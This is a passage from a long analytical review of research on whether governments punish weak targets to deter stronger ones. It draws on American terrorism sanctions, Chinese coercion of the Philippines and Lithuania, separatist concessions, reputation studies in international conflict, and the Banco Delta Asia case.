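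With the paper's illustrative values (p = 0.3, k = 0.35 and φ = 0.18), the government imposes sanctions only on states with a capacity between about 1.17 and 1.67, and only some of the time. The paper puts Pakistan and Syria in this middle group. It suggests that the United States suspected Saudi Arabia of helping al-Qaeda in the 1990s but did not impose sanctions because of oil prices and Saudi purchases of American government debt.

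They tested the prediction on 85 states where terrorists had attacked American interests, using data from 1970 to 2005. The United States imposed sanctions on these states 164 times. As a state's capacity increased, the probability of sanctions first rose and then fell. This pattern appeared on four measures of capacity, including income per person, although the fall was clear in only three. The number of attacks on American interests made no significant difference to the probability of sanctions.

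The result has limits. The study counted American sanctions imposed for any reason, because governments can rarely prove sponsorship and may cite a different reason when they punish it. In the mid-1990s, for example, the United States imposed sanctions on Syria over drug trafficking, although few people considered Syria important in the drug trade. The study also left out the G8 countries, NATO allies and other major powers, so the strong states in the test are strong only by the standards of the developing world.

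The government in this model has no audience. It uses sanctions only to weaken a terrorist group, yet it still spares strong states because punishing them would hurt the government too much. Sparing strong states and punishing a weaker one is therefore not enough evidence that a government meant to send a warning. The weakest states also escape, although punishing them would hurt the government least. A government that only wanted an easy victim would start with them, so presumed guilt seems to matter too.

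### China and its neighbours

China claims all the land features in the South China Sea, and Brunei, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam dispute its claims. The political scientist Ketian Zhang has studied when China coerces these neighbours. She defines coercion as using threats or harmful acts to make them change their conduct. The acts range from cancelled visits and import bans to ramming ships and military force.

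Zhang (2019), in *Cautious Bully*, argues that the main benefit China expects from coercion is a reputation for resolve among other states. China weighs its need for this reputation against the economic cost, which depends on how much it relies on the target for markets or supplies. It coerces when the need is high and the cost is low, and holds back when the need is low. When both are high, it coerces only over the most important issues, such as Taiwan. If the target is likely to draw closer to the United States or other allies, China prefers tools other than military force.

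Zhang measures the need for a reputation partly by the number of challenges to China's claims, such as new buildings on disputed islands or oil contracts with foreign companies. She also measures press coverage, reviewing 11,621 reports from three international news agencies. A challenger knows what it has done, but other states may not notice unless the press reports it. If they don't, China loses less by not responding.

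| Period | Need to show resolve | Economic cost | Danger of driving neighbours towards rivals | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–99 | High | Low | Low | Yes, some of it military |
| 2000–06 | Low | High | High | No |
| From 2007 | High | Low | High | Yes, none of it military |

The pattern fits her theory, but it also fits the simpler theory that China cared only about the economic cost, because that cost and the need to show resolve changed at the same times and in opposite directions. Also, when neighbours challenge China more often, it has more occasions to coerce them, whether or not others are watching.

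Zhang's documents and interviews are better evidence that China wanted to warn others. In March 1992 an internal publication of China's State Oceanic Administration argued that China had to show more resolve to make great powers stop investing in Vietnamese oil exploration in waters China claimed. A government institute's internal report, published in 2008, suggested that China "selectively disrupt and stop" other claimants' activities. In its next report, the institute was particularly concerned about Vietnam and the Philippines because they were trying to publicise the dispute. Policy analysts and scholars told Zhang that China was killing the chicken to scare the monkey, and that the warning was meant for all the claimants.

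Her main case began on 10 April 2012, when a Philippine naval ship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen at Scarborough Shoal. In earlier years China had settled such incidents through diplomats. This time the Philippines released photographs of the fishermen with an armed sailor behind them, and Reuters reported on the photographs before China responded. China sent patrol ships, and by 9 May it was keeping Filipino fishermen out of the shoal. It also held up 1,500 containers of Philippine bananas, officially because of pests, and stopped visits by ministers. The banana ban lasted about a month, and the Philippine press estimated that it cost growers roughly $23 million.

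The economic cost to China was small. Bai Ming of the Chinese commerce ministry said trade between the two countries made up 30% of Philippine trade but only 0.89% of China's. During the standoff, the *People's Daily* wrote that China would not mind creating a "Scarborough model" to deter any transgression. The senior diplomat Dai Bingguo said China would not let other countries bully it, "especially small countries like the Philippines". One analyst told Zhang that China needed to "achieve a deterrent effect on surrounding countries". A former government analyst said China was also thinking of Japan, with which it had a separate dispute over the Senkaku Islands, and a Japanese diplomat agreed. Japan was much stronger than the Philippines, so this is rare direct testimony that a government punished a weaker state with a stronger one in mind.

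Most of Zhang's interviews took place three or more years after the standoff, when interviewees may have preferred to describe it as a warning to the region rather than a dispute over fishing. The internal reports and newspaper threats from before April 2012 don't have this problem. But China also wanted the shoal itself. The Philippine ships eventually withdrew, China's stayed, and a former official who was involved told Zhang simply that the Philippines "had done too much in the past". A wish to warn others probably played a part, but it is hard to say whether China would have acted differently without it.

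Zhang rules out some other explanations. Patrol crews followed detailed orders from the central government, and the Politburo Standing Committee, China's highest decision-making body, made the decisions on Scarborough. So captains weren't just choosing the boats that were easiest to ram. Nationalist anger doesn't seem to have forced the government to act either, since discussion on a popular nationalist website took off only after the official media had reported the standoff.

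Weakness alone cannot explain why China concentrated its coercion on the Philippines and Vietnam, because Brunei is far smaller and the Philippines had a defence treaty with the United States. A Philippine newspaper column, the Daily Tribune's *Need to coerce*, quotes a scholar it calls Shang (apparently Zhang) as saying that China coerces the Philippines the most to warn others. According to the column, China singled out the Philippines because it generated publicity more eagerly than other claimants.

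Zhang notes that China, unlike the United States, rarely announces economic sanctions, perhaps because silence lets it deny breaking World Trade Organization rules. Observers can still guess why the bananas are rotting, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that China does not want to warn them.

Zhang extended her argument to disputes over Taiwan and Tibet in her book *China's Gambit* (2023). She also cites research by Ahsan Butt suggesting that American leaders cared about showing resolve when they invaded Iraq in 2003.

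Lithuania is a more recent example of a small target with a large audience. In November 2021 it let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name, where other European countries had used "Taipei". China downgraded diplomatic relations, and in December Lithuanian exporters found that the Chinese customs system no longer recognised their country. China also pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts. The European Union took the matter to the WTO, while China denied breaking any trade rules.

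Many other EU members hosted offices under the "Taipei" name and could have let Taiwan rename them, so Lithuania had many potential imitators. By involving German and other foreign companies, China also quarrelled with much more important trading partners, which is odd if it only wanted a target it could punish with little loss to itself. However, Lithuania sold so little directly to China that Beijing could hardly hurt it in any other way. China also wanted Lithuania itself to change the name, and according to Zhang's theory it will accept heavy losses over Taiwan anyway. The Lithuanian case shows more signs of exemplary punishment than the banana ban does, but China might have done the same to a country that nobody was likely to copy.

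### Separatists and those who may follow them

Research on separatist movements comes closer to the test suggested above, because countries differ in how many other groups might make similar demands. The political scientist Barbara Walter reasoned that a government with many ethnic groups has more to lose by conceding to one of them, so it should fight early challengers to discourage the rest, like the chain store that still faces possible competitors in many towns.

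*Building Reputation* (Walter 2006), which used data on separatist movements from 1956 to 2002, found that governments conceded less in countries with more ethnic groups and when the land that other groups might claim was more valuable. Governments that refused one challenger were less likely to face a second or third. In a later experiment by Dustin Tingley and Walter, which Zhang cites, most participants invested more in their reputations when they expected to play a game many times.

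Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, tested the finding with a new dataset of 464 movements in 120 countries. Gaps in the data had limited Walter to 86 movements, with too many violent ones and too few from rich democracies. Sambanis and colleagues also thought she had missed many concessions. Her data show none to the Nagas and Tripuris, for example, although India gave them their own states in 1963 and 1972, and none to the Eritreans, who gained independence from Ethiopia. For 51 movements in both datasets, Walter recorded no concession in 59% of cases, while Sambanis and colleagues recorded none in 4%, or in 16% under a stricter definition.

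They then reran Walter's model on the movements that appeared in both datasets, using their own record of concessions. The effect of the number of ethnic groups shrank and was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance in Walter's original data when they left out India, which had supplied almost a tenth of the movements. In a new analysis of 101 movements, governments of countries with more ethnic groups were, if anything, more willing to concede.

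This seriously weakens the claim that governments fight separatists to influence an audience. The number of ethnic groups is a crude measure of that audience, though, since many groups may never want autonomy. Sambanis and colleagues themselves think governments may still care about setting a precedent under narrower conditions.

In *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, Bormann and Savun looked for such conditions by studying the groups that watch. They noted that Erika Forsberg and Desirée Nilsson had also failed to find that concessions to one group encourage others to fight. Bormann and Savun argued that a concession should encourage rebellion only if the first group won it by fighting, and only among groups with grievances of their own. In India, for instance, Nehru conceded to peaceful language movements, and other groups made similar demands without taking up arms. After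 Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists in the late 1960s, violent movements spread in the north-east. In 1989 a Bodo rebel leader said that the government negotiated only with groups that showed their force.

The data cover 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries from 1946 to 2013. When one group had won autonomy after fighting, other groups that had neither autonomy nor a share in central government became more likely to start a separatist war. The probability that such a group would do so rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year, but the effect almost disappeared within ten years. Concessions to groups that had not fought had no such effect. Autonomy encouraged others mainly before 1990, which may explain why Forsberg, whose data run from 1989 to 2004, found no such effect.

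These results give governments a reason to avoid rewarding rebels, but they do not show that governments act on that reason. Walter claimed that governments do, but Sambanis and colleagues could not confirm it. The results also concern the harm done by conceding, which may be much larger than any gain from fighting.

### Weak challengers and strong ones

None of these studies tests whether governments fight weak separatists to deter strong ones. Counting the ethnic groups in a country gives a tiny minority the same weight as a powerful one. Walter's model also included the share of the population that belonged to minorities who might make demands, and governments conceded less when that share was larger. But this measure doesn't distinguish one large minority from several small ones, and the effect was no longer significant at the usual 5% level once the record of concessions was corrected.

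Sambanis and colleagues found that groups with a larger share of the population tended to receive more concessions, as one would expect if governments resist the groups that are easiest to resist. They also argue that fighting a weak challenger is unlikely to deter a strong one, so a government should worry about its reputation only when present and future challengers are similar in strength. They offer this as a possible refinement of Walter's theory but do not test it.

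Bormann and Savun checked whether concessions to larger groups had a stronger effect on other groups. Grants of autonomy did, but only in the first year. They also found that other groups were more likely to rebel when the government had defeated the first group and then given it autonomy anyway. When the rebels had won, no new separatist war followed a grant of autonomy. This fits Treisman's argument that a government reveals little about its resolve by conceding to a challenger it cannot beat, although there may have been few such cases.

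A direct test would be whether governments are harder on a small movement when a large one has yet to make its demands. Germann's updated version of the dataset, SDM 2.0, should make this possible. It covers 502 movements from 1945 to 2020 and records each group's characteristics and dealings with the state.

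## Do observers carry the lesson from weak targets to strong ones?

Even if China had Japan in mind when it punished the Philippines in 2012, Japanese officials may not have learned anything from it. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether states judge a government by how it has treated others. Most of their evidence comes from wars and military threats, where resolve means willingness to risk war. They also have more evidence about backing down than about punishing.

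### The doubters

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped develop Cold War deterrence theory, argued that if the United States failed to respond to Soviet probes in one region, the Soviet Union would try bolder ones elsewhere. He thought the deaths of 30,000 Americans in the Korean War were "undoubtedly worth it" for their effect on Soviet expectations, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note in *What American Credibility Myth?* (2016).

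Ted Hopf examined this belief in *Peripheral Visions* (1994), a study of deterrence and American policy in the Third World between 1965 and 1990. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), he found that Soviet leaders drew no conclusions from American conduct in peripheral regions about what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. This is consistent with observers discounting lessons from minor places, but it is weaker evidence about weak targets, because some of these conflicts were very difficult. The United States left Vietnam only after enormous losses, and by Treisman's reasoning such a withdrawal shouldn't suggest that it would abandon West Germany. John Orme disagreed with Hopf's reading of the record, arguing that in several cases Soviet leaders did take a feeble American response as a sign that the United States lacked resolve.

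Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) draws on psychology to argue that when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute it to the circumstances, so they don't expect it to back down next time. When an adversary stands firm, which they dislike, they attribute it to its character. On this view, a state can earn a reputation for toughness among its enemies but not one for weakness. The calculation for a punishment that does the sender little harm gave the opposite result, since sparing the small firm ruined the sender's reputation and punishing it gained almost nothing.

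In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press found that Nazi leaders in the 1930s and American policymakers in the Cold War predicted what their opponents would do by considering how strong they were and how much they had at stake. He found no evidence that these leaders relied on their opponents' record of backing down. If all strong observers think this way, a sender gains nothing by punishing a weak violator in front of them, because they will consider how hard they themselves would be to punish and whether the sender cares enough to do it.

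Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think Press and the other doubters looked for reputations in the wrong place. Leaders judge how much an opponent cares about an issue partly from its past conduct. Once they have formed a view, they may talk only about the opponent's interests and never mention that conduct. Leaders in the middle of a crisis also have fresher evidence, such as troop movements and negotiations. An opponent's reputation should matter most earlier, when leaders are deciding whether to start a crisis.

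The Falklands War is their main example. Before Argentina invaded the islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain had dealt with colonial disputes since Suez in 1956 by bargaining rather than fighting. The most recent case was Rhodesia, where by his account Britain had abandoned 600,000 British subjects. After the invasion, the participants hardly mentioned Britain's conduct in earlier disputes, so a historian who studied only the crisis would miss the influence of that conduct.

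Argentina did learn from Britain's past, then, but it learned the wrong lesson. If a war over Rhodesia would have harmed Britain more than a war over the Falklands, Britain's restraint in Rhodesia was weak evidence of what it would do in the Falklands.

### After a state yields or wins

To test their view, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used a list of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to full wars. For each pair of states in each year, they recorded whether one had started a dispute with the other. They counted only disputes that other states started, because leaders who have just backed down sometimes seek a confrontation. For example, in 1975, soon after the American defeat in Vietnam, President Gerald Ford responded aggressively when Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez*.

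Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo gave a state a bad record if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it used force and achieved all its aims. They chose these two outcomes because others are ambiguous. A state that fights a stronger enemy and loses, for example, may look weak or determined. The record counted in full in the first year and faded by a tenth each year after that. They also took account of the two states' power, distance, alliances and political systems. Most of the analysis also took account of how many disputes the potential target had recently been in.

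The table compares states that yielded or won in the previous year with states that had not done so in the previous ten.

| What the state did | Who might challenge it | Chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded without fighting | Any state | More than doubled |
| Yielded without fighting | States it had not yielded to | Up by about 60% |
| Yielded over territory | Any state, over territory | More than fifteen times as high |
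| Fought and won | Any state | Down by about a third |

Mercer seems to be wrong that states don't get a bad reputation for backing down. States that had no part in the original dispute also reacted, though less than the state that won the concession. A change of leader made no clear difference.

Yielding does somewhat more harm than winning does good, but the difference is much smaller than in the example of the small firm. That makes sense, since most states lose more in a war than a government loses by fining a small company. The benefit of winning is also less certain than the harm of yielding, since it appears only when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo account for how many disputes a state has been in. They need to do this because states that fight often have both more victories and more enemies.

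The most encouraging result for general deterrence, reported in a footnote, is that the benefit of winning became slightly larger when the state that had lost was left out of the analysis. The loser had learned that its opponent would fight, but it also had a grievance, which onlookers who had seen the same fight usually did not.

None of these figures separates easy victories from hard-won ones. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compare a state's strength with its possible challenger's, but not with that of the opponents it had beaten before. They give the Second World War and the Soviet suppression of the Prague Spring in 1968 as examples of victory, and count the two the same in their data. The drop of a third is an average over both kinds of victory, so it could come entirely from the hard-won ones.

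Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, a political scientist who studies American threats, raised a more basic objection in War on the Rocks' *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016). Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measured how disputes ended, not what anyone thought of either side's resolve. Challengers may avoid some states simply because those states are good at winning. This is a fair criticism of the result for victories, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say that winning could create a reputation for strength instead of resolve. The criticism also applies in part to the result for yielding, since a state in temporary trouble might both give way and attract challengers. Lasting weakness is a less likely explanation, because the result held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared the same pair of states at different times.

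Other statistical studies have mixed results. Paul Huth and various co-authors repeatedly found that states that had been conciliatory in one crisis fared worse later against the same adversary, but they often found the same for states that had bullied their opponent. Vesna Danilovic found that a state's interests in a dispute were a better predictor than its reputation of whether it could deter an attack on an ally, which is closer to Press's view.

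### Similar observers and similar disputes

Yielding over territory had a very large effect on later territorial challenges, while yielding over other issues had a far smaller effect that fell just short of statistical significance. Observers seem to consider how closely the earlier case resembles their own.

Crescenzi (2007), in *Reputation and Interstate Conflict*, built a model of this kind of learning. A state that wants to know how another will treat it, but has little experience of dealing with it, looks for a third state like itself and sees how that one fared. One can write a bare version of the idea, much simpler than Crescenzi's own model, as a weighted sum:

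Lᵢ = Σₖ sᵢₖ bₖ

Here Lᵢ is what observer i learns about the sender's toughness, bₖ is 1 if the sender punished target k and −1 if it backed down, and sᵢₖ measures how closely the observer resembles that target, from 0 to 1. Suppose a government has punished five small firms and backed down against one large one. Another small firm gives each small case a weight of 0.9 and the large case 0.1, so its Lᵢ is 4.4. Another large firm gives each small case 0.1 and the large case 0.9, so its Lᵢ is −0.4. The small firm concludes that the government is tough, while the large firm concludes that it is a little soft.

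Crescenzi asked whether two states are more likely to come into conflict when one has a bad reputation from its dealings with others. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite his article as evidence that states acquire reputations for violence. A reputation of that kind goes with more conflict, whereas a reputation for resolve, which he didn't study, is supposed to bring fewer challenges. His work supports the idea that states learn from what happens to others, but it doesn't show that they become more obedient.

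Whether observers judge by similarity or by cost, a strong observer has reason to discount the punishment of a weak target. The two explanations lead to different predictions when the sender lets the weak target go unpunished. If observers judge by similarity, a strong observer should discount that too, because it has little in common with the target, but if they judge by cost, it should learn a great deal from the sender's leniency.

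Saddam Hussein judged how the United States would act against Iraq partly by how it had acted against much smaller opponents, the militias of Beirut and Mogadishu. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo quote him as saying that the Americans withdrew from Lebanon "immediately when some marines were killed" in 1983. He also noted that American troops had stopped short of Baghdad in 1991 and left Somalia in 1993, and that the United States had been reluctant to risk casualties over Kosovo in 1999. He concluded that it would not accept the losses needed to overthrow him. He always saw American restraint in these episodes, and the many occasions on which the United States did use force impressed him much less.

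He was wrong about 2003. Perhaps his evidence was out of date because American resolve had changed after the attacks of September 2001. He is only one leader, and an unusually isolated one, but he clearly carried a lesson from small cases to a large one.

### What other states learn from sanctions

The closest study on economic sanctions is Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013). It examines sanctions threats that the United States made between 1971 and 2000, and explains whether the threatened state gave in by how the United States had recently dealt with other states that defied it.

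According to *US Backdowns Undermine Sanctions*, a summary of the study, Peterson found strong evidence that targets were less likely to give in when the United States had recently backed down from a threat against someone else. He found weaker evidence that they were more likely to give in when it had recently carried one out. This fits the asymmetry in the example of the two firms if most targets expect the United States to keep its word.

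The match is encouraging but rough. Strong evidence of an effect doesn't show that the effect is large, and weak evidence may only mean that there were too few cases of one kind. The study compares backing down with imposing sanctions, not cheap cases with expensive ones. Peterson's observers are also states that the United States had already threatened, and they may pay closer attention than a state that is only thinking about breaking a rule.

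Some threats are much more expensive to carry out than others. *Reputations in Economic Coercion* (Kleinberg, 2008) illustrates this with the American dispute with China over human rights. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, members of Congress regularly threatened to end China's normal trading privileges. A business council estimated that ending them could eliminate 100,000 American jobs. China refused to yield, and in May 1994 President Bill Clinton announced that he would renew the privileges without conditions. Critics called it a humiliating capitulation.

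Kleinberg argues that a sender that repeatedly fails to carry out its threats weakens its later ones, and her statistical findings suggest that senders should mind their reputations. But the Chinese case ought to have damaged the United States' reputation less than critics feared. Few governments would have given up that much trade over another country's human rights record, so other states had little reason to lower their opinion of the United States. China did learn that this particular threat was empty, but a small country that sold little to the United States would have been foolish to count on the same leniency.

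Scholars of sanctions had long assumed that third states take a sanction as a warning. Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, tried to test this on a large scale. He reasoned that a state will pay most attention when the target resembles it and when the sender is powerful and imposes sanctions often. He therefore studied only American sanctions and picked two groups of likely observers. The first was the target's neighbours. The second, used when the United States had punished a government for abusing human rights, was other governments that also abused them.

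For the neighbours, he had about 3,000 observations from 1971 to 2000. He asked whether more American sanctions in a region led other states there to vote with the United States more often at the United Nations, or to have less tense relations with it. For the human rights abusers, he had about 300 observations from 1981 to 2000. He asked the same two questions, and also whether they treated their own people better. He designed the tests to make an effect as easy as possible to find. In all five tests, the effect of sanctions was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

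The first two measures are poor. A vote at the United Nations may have nothing to do with the conduct that brought sanctions on a neighbour. The human rights result is better evidence because it concerns the same kind of offence. Governments received a score from 0 to 8 based on torture, political killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. Each extra American sanction over human rights was associated with an improvement of 0.005 points in other abusive governments' scores, and even the upper end of the usual margin of error is below 0.04.

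Venteicher thinks other states probably noticed the sanctions. They may have done nothing, or some may have fallen into line while others became more defiant, so that the two reactions cancelled out. He cites the argument that Western governments use sanctions against human rights abusers precisely because they cost little. If so, that could also explain the lack of an overall response, since an abusive government would learn little from such sanctions about what the United States would give up to stop it. His tests can't confirm this because he counted every sanction equally, regardless of its cost or the target's size.

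### Does cheap force make threats less believable?

Chamberlain's *Cheap Threats* (2016) examines how the cost of threats to the sender helps explain why the United States struggles to coerce weak states. It focuses on threats meant to make a state do something, such as withdraw from territory, rather than threats meant to stop it from acting. Towards the end of the Cold War, she argued, the United States made force much cheaper by relying on volunteers, contractors, precision bombing, drones and allies, and by borrowing to pay for its wars. Governments that aren't serious avoid making threats that are expensive to carry out. Once almost any American president could afford to carry out a threat, making one no longer showed that he was determined to win.

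Her figures appear to support this. In Cold War crises, 55% of American threats succeeded, compared with 25% afterwards. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, points out that these percentages come from just 19 cases, eleven in the first period and eight in the second. That means six threats succeeded in the first period and two in the second. If the real success rate had been the same in both periods, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in five (p = 0.198).

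Sechser also disputes three of the six Cold War successes:

- In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly sent China a secret nuclear threat through the Indian prime minister, which ended the Korean War. There is no evidence that China ever received it, and China made no concession that it hadn't already agreed to.
- In 1970 American warships went to the Mediterranean while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan. Sechser says that their purpose was to keep the Soviet Union out, and that breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks.
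- In 1972 the United States bombed Hanoi and Haiphong, and North Vietnam then signed a peace agreement. It had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier. The United States also had to carry out the threat, so the threat itself had not worked.

Without these three, the Cold War success rate falls to 27%, almost the same as the later one. Sechser argues only that the three cases are too ambiguous to support the idea of a golden age of American threats, not that all three were clear failures. However, he re-examined only Cold War successes, and an equally critical review of the other cases might change the figures again. The count is weak evidence for either side because three doubtful cases can erase the whole difference.

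Sechser's stronger objection is to the reasoning. If force is so cheap for the United States, no one should doubt that it will use it. Amy Zegart, whom he cites, argues that drones make American threats *more* believable because they cost little and the United States can keep using them for a long time. Sechser thinks the real problem is that force isn't cheap enough, because although bombing is cheap, the long ground wars that would defeat a stubborn enemy are still very expensive. In 2011 Muammar Qaddafi could hear President Obama say that no American ground troops would go to Libya. In Sechser's view, this was a perfectly clear signal that there was a limit to what the United States would do.

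Chamberlain's reply to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks comes close to this position. She distinguishes a state's willingness to start military action, to go on bearing losses, and to inflict severe violence. In Libya, the United States was quite willing to start military action but had little willingness to bear losses or inflict severe violence. By her count, it carried out every threat of military action it made in a crisis between 1945 and 2007 if the target didn't give in. Most of its threats after the Cold War failed anyway. Saddam believed that the Americans would attack and still refused to concede.

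The figures from the two-firm example show how Chamberlain and Zegart can both be right. Suppose that air strikes cost a government 20 and a ground war costs it 80, while its resolve is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. There is an 80% chance that it is willing to launch air strikes. If drones cut the cost of strikes to 5, the chance rises to 95%, so the threat of strikes becomes more credible, as Zegart says. But once the government launches strikes, observers should put the chance that it would also fight a ground war at 25% if the strikes cost it 20, and at only 21% if they cost it 5. Observers therefore learn less about the government's resolve from lower-cost strikes, as Chamberlain says.

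Whether the threat of bombing is enough to make a ruler comply depends on the demand. If the United States tells him to close one weapons plant, he may well decide that the plant isn't worth a month of bombing, even if he doesn't know whether a ground war would follow. If it tells him to give up power, he will sit through the bombing unless he expects an invasion.

The same distinction applies to a strong state watching a weak one being punished. The sender risks little by using drones because the weak state can't shoot many of them down or strike back. A strong observer can do both, so punishing it would still be risky, and the sender's readiness to bomb someone else is hardly relevant.

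The United States had a perfect record of carrying out its threats in the crises Chamberlain studied, which is some of the best evidence that observers discount punishments that are easy for the punisher. If follow-through alone built a reputation for resolve, few governments should have had a better one. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that she looked only at crises, so her cases may leave out states that took the American record seriously and never provoked the United States. That is possible, and nobody can count the crises that didn't happen. But it wouldn't explain why rulers like Saddam, who were sure the strikes would come, were willing to endure them.

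### Experiments and surveys

In an experiment reported in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019) described a crisis between two unnamed countries to members of the American public. They varied the countries' features independently to estimate how much each one mattered. Respondents judged a country's resolve largely by its capabilities, its stakes, its signals of intent and its past behavior, so Press and his critics each described part of how people judge resolve. Respondents also thought democracies less resolved than autocracies, and a group of elite decision-makers agreed with them about this and about how to interpret costly signals.

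People do seem to care, then, about how much a country sacrifices in the current crisis, but this is different from considering how much it sacrificed to punish someone else in the past.

Laboratory versions of the chain-store game are closer to the theory. But the experiment mentioned earlier, which Tingley and Walter describe in *Reputation Building in International Relations* (2011), varied the number of rivals, not their size. A 2025 experiment by Wayne and colleagues varied whether people judged an adversary's resolve alone or in groups, and found that they tend to rate it higher in groups.

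No study appears to have tested the discount directly. An experimenter could tell people that a government had punished a violator, vary how strong the violator was and how much the government lost by punishing it, and then ask how the government would treat a strong violator. Researchers could also use Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data to check whether victories over weak states deter strong challengers less than victories over strong states do, because measures of national power exist for the states that lost.

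A recent survey about China comes closest to addressing this question in a real setting. Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) analysed 2022 survey responses from 13,051 people in eleven Asian and Pacific countries in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*. Respondents imagined a deadly accidental clash between their own country's forces and China's. In the scenario, China demanded to arrest their country's commander and privately threatened economic punishment and, if necessary, force. On average, respondents estimated a 64.2% chance that China would use force, a 64.4% chance that it would impose serious economic punishment, and a 47.4% chance that it would back down.

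China has imposed economic penalties on many countries in recent years but has fought no major war for decades. People nevertheless thought economic punishment and force about equally likely, when they should have thought economic punishment clearly more likely if China's record mattered much. People in India, Vietnam and the Philippines did not expect force more than others did, even though China has used force against these countries or seized territory from them. After adjustment for other differences, they rated economic punishment almost six points less likely than others did.

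Perceived power mattered more. People who considered China militarily strong put the chance of force at 65.5%, compared with 59.8% among the rest. Feelings about China mattered about as much. People who disliked China put its chance of backing down at 41%, compared with 55% among those who liked it. Chubb and colleagues can't tell whether dislike makes people expect toughness or expecting toughness makes them dislike China.

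The answers from individual countries show no simple pattern of learning from the punishment of others. Among countries that China has punished economically, Australians (71.1%) and South Koreans (68.4%) gave high estimates of economic punishment, while Filipinos (63.5%) and Japanese (62.2%) were slightly below average. New Zealanders, at 70.8%, may have been thinking of Australia, which would fit Crescenzi's idea that states learn from others like themselves. But neither New Zealand nor Australia has a territorial claim in the scenario, and people in countries without claims generally expected China to be tougher.

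Ten years after the Scarborough standoff, Filipinos gave China a 51.6% chance of backing down, and the Japanese gave it 42.0%. So people in the country China had punished thought it more likely to back down than did people in the stronger country that the punishment was supposedly meant to warn. This comparison can't show what the Japanese would have thought without the standoff, and the public may know little about it. Respondents also read in the scenario that China had made threats, which left less room for its reputation to affect their answers. Officials who decide whether to challenge China have better information and more reason to study its past conduct, but these surveys didn't include them.

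## Has sanctioning small banks and refiners restrained the large ones?

Chinese banks and oil companies have far more at stake than people answering a survey. For two decades, American sanctions on North Korea, Iran and Russia have threatened both large and small Chinese firms, but the United States has mostly punished small ones. The large firms' later behavior is the closest thing to a real test of whether punishing weak violators restrains strong ones.

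### How secondary sanctions work

A primary sanction binds the people of the country that imposes it. When the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs most American sanctions, lists an Iranian company, Americans may not deal with it and must freeze any of its property they hold. This doesn't stop a Chinese refinery from buying the company's oil. Secondary sanctions penalize outsiders for doing business with a party already under sanctions, which forces the refinery, or its bank, to choose between its Iranian business and its American business.

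For a bank, doing business with America mostly means dealing in dollars. A bank in Shanghai usually sends dollars to Brazil through a correspondent account, an account it holds at a bank in the United States. Several laws let the Treasury make American banks close such accounts. One is Section 311 of the Patriot Act of 2001, which lets the Treasury declare a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern". A bank that loses its accounts can't easily make dollar payments, and banks in other countries drop it because they fear losing their own accounts.

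Being cut off from the dollar system hurts a bank more if it does more dollar business, so the threat is most frightening to large international banks. But punishing those banks would also hurt the United States most. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) is the world's largest bank by assets. American companies that trade with China depend on payments through ICBC and its state-owned peers, and American banks have claims on them. Cutting off one of these banks would leave many of those payments stuck. China could also retaliate, for instance by withholding the rare earths that American manufacturers need.

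In September 2019, the United States sanctioned two subsidiaries of COSCO, China's giant state shipping company, for carrying Iranian oil. Oil traders avoided COSCO's tankers, and the price of hiring a tanker rose sharply around the world. Four months later the Treasury lifted the sanctions on the subsidiary that owned the ships.

### Banco Delta Asia

In September 2005 the Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a family-owned bank in Macau, under Section 311 for laundering North Korean money. Customers withdrew $133 million within six days, or 34% of all deposits, according to the International Herald Tribune's *Squeeze on Banco Delta Asia hit North Korea where it hurt* (2007). The bank had therefore held only about $390 million in deposits. The Macau government took it over and froze about $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea. All this happened when the Treasury had only proposed cutting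 the bank off, in a rule it did not make final until March 2007.

Investigators had found suspicious money in almost every bank in Macau. In The New York Times' *Trail Led to Macao As Focus of North Korean Corruption* (2007), David Asher, who coordinated the State Department's work on North Korea during the investigation, called Banco Delta Asia "an easy target" because it was small enough to fail without bringing down the financial system. The newspaper added that the bank had never been the main offender in Macau. The evidence gave the Treasury grounds to consider the same penalty for much larger banks, including the local branch of the Bank of China, but the Treasury did not act against that bank.

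Asher told Congress even more plainly on 18 April 2007, "We were trying to kill the chicken to scare the monkeys" (quoted by the blog China Matters in *David Asher's Dead End*, 2007). The monkeys, he said, were big Chinese banks that did hundreds of millions of dollars of business in North Korea. By then the United States had agreed to let North Korea have its $25 million back to restart nuclear weapons talks. Congressman Brad Sherman observed that the chicken had been returned and asked, "is the monkey still scared?"

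Asher had left government by then and had his own policy to defend. The Treasury, however, insisted at the time that it had acted to protect American institutions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *No more gambling on North Korea*. Stuart Levey, the Treasury official in charge, said in his *Prepared Remarks* of March 2007 that the target was the bank and not Macau. But in the U.S. Treasury announcement of 2005, he had also spoken of "warning the global community" about the bank. Clearly, the Treasury meant to warn others and the bank's size affected the choice, but only Asher's testimony shows that the warning was meant for large Chinese banks in particular.

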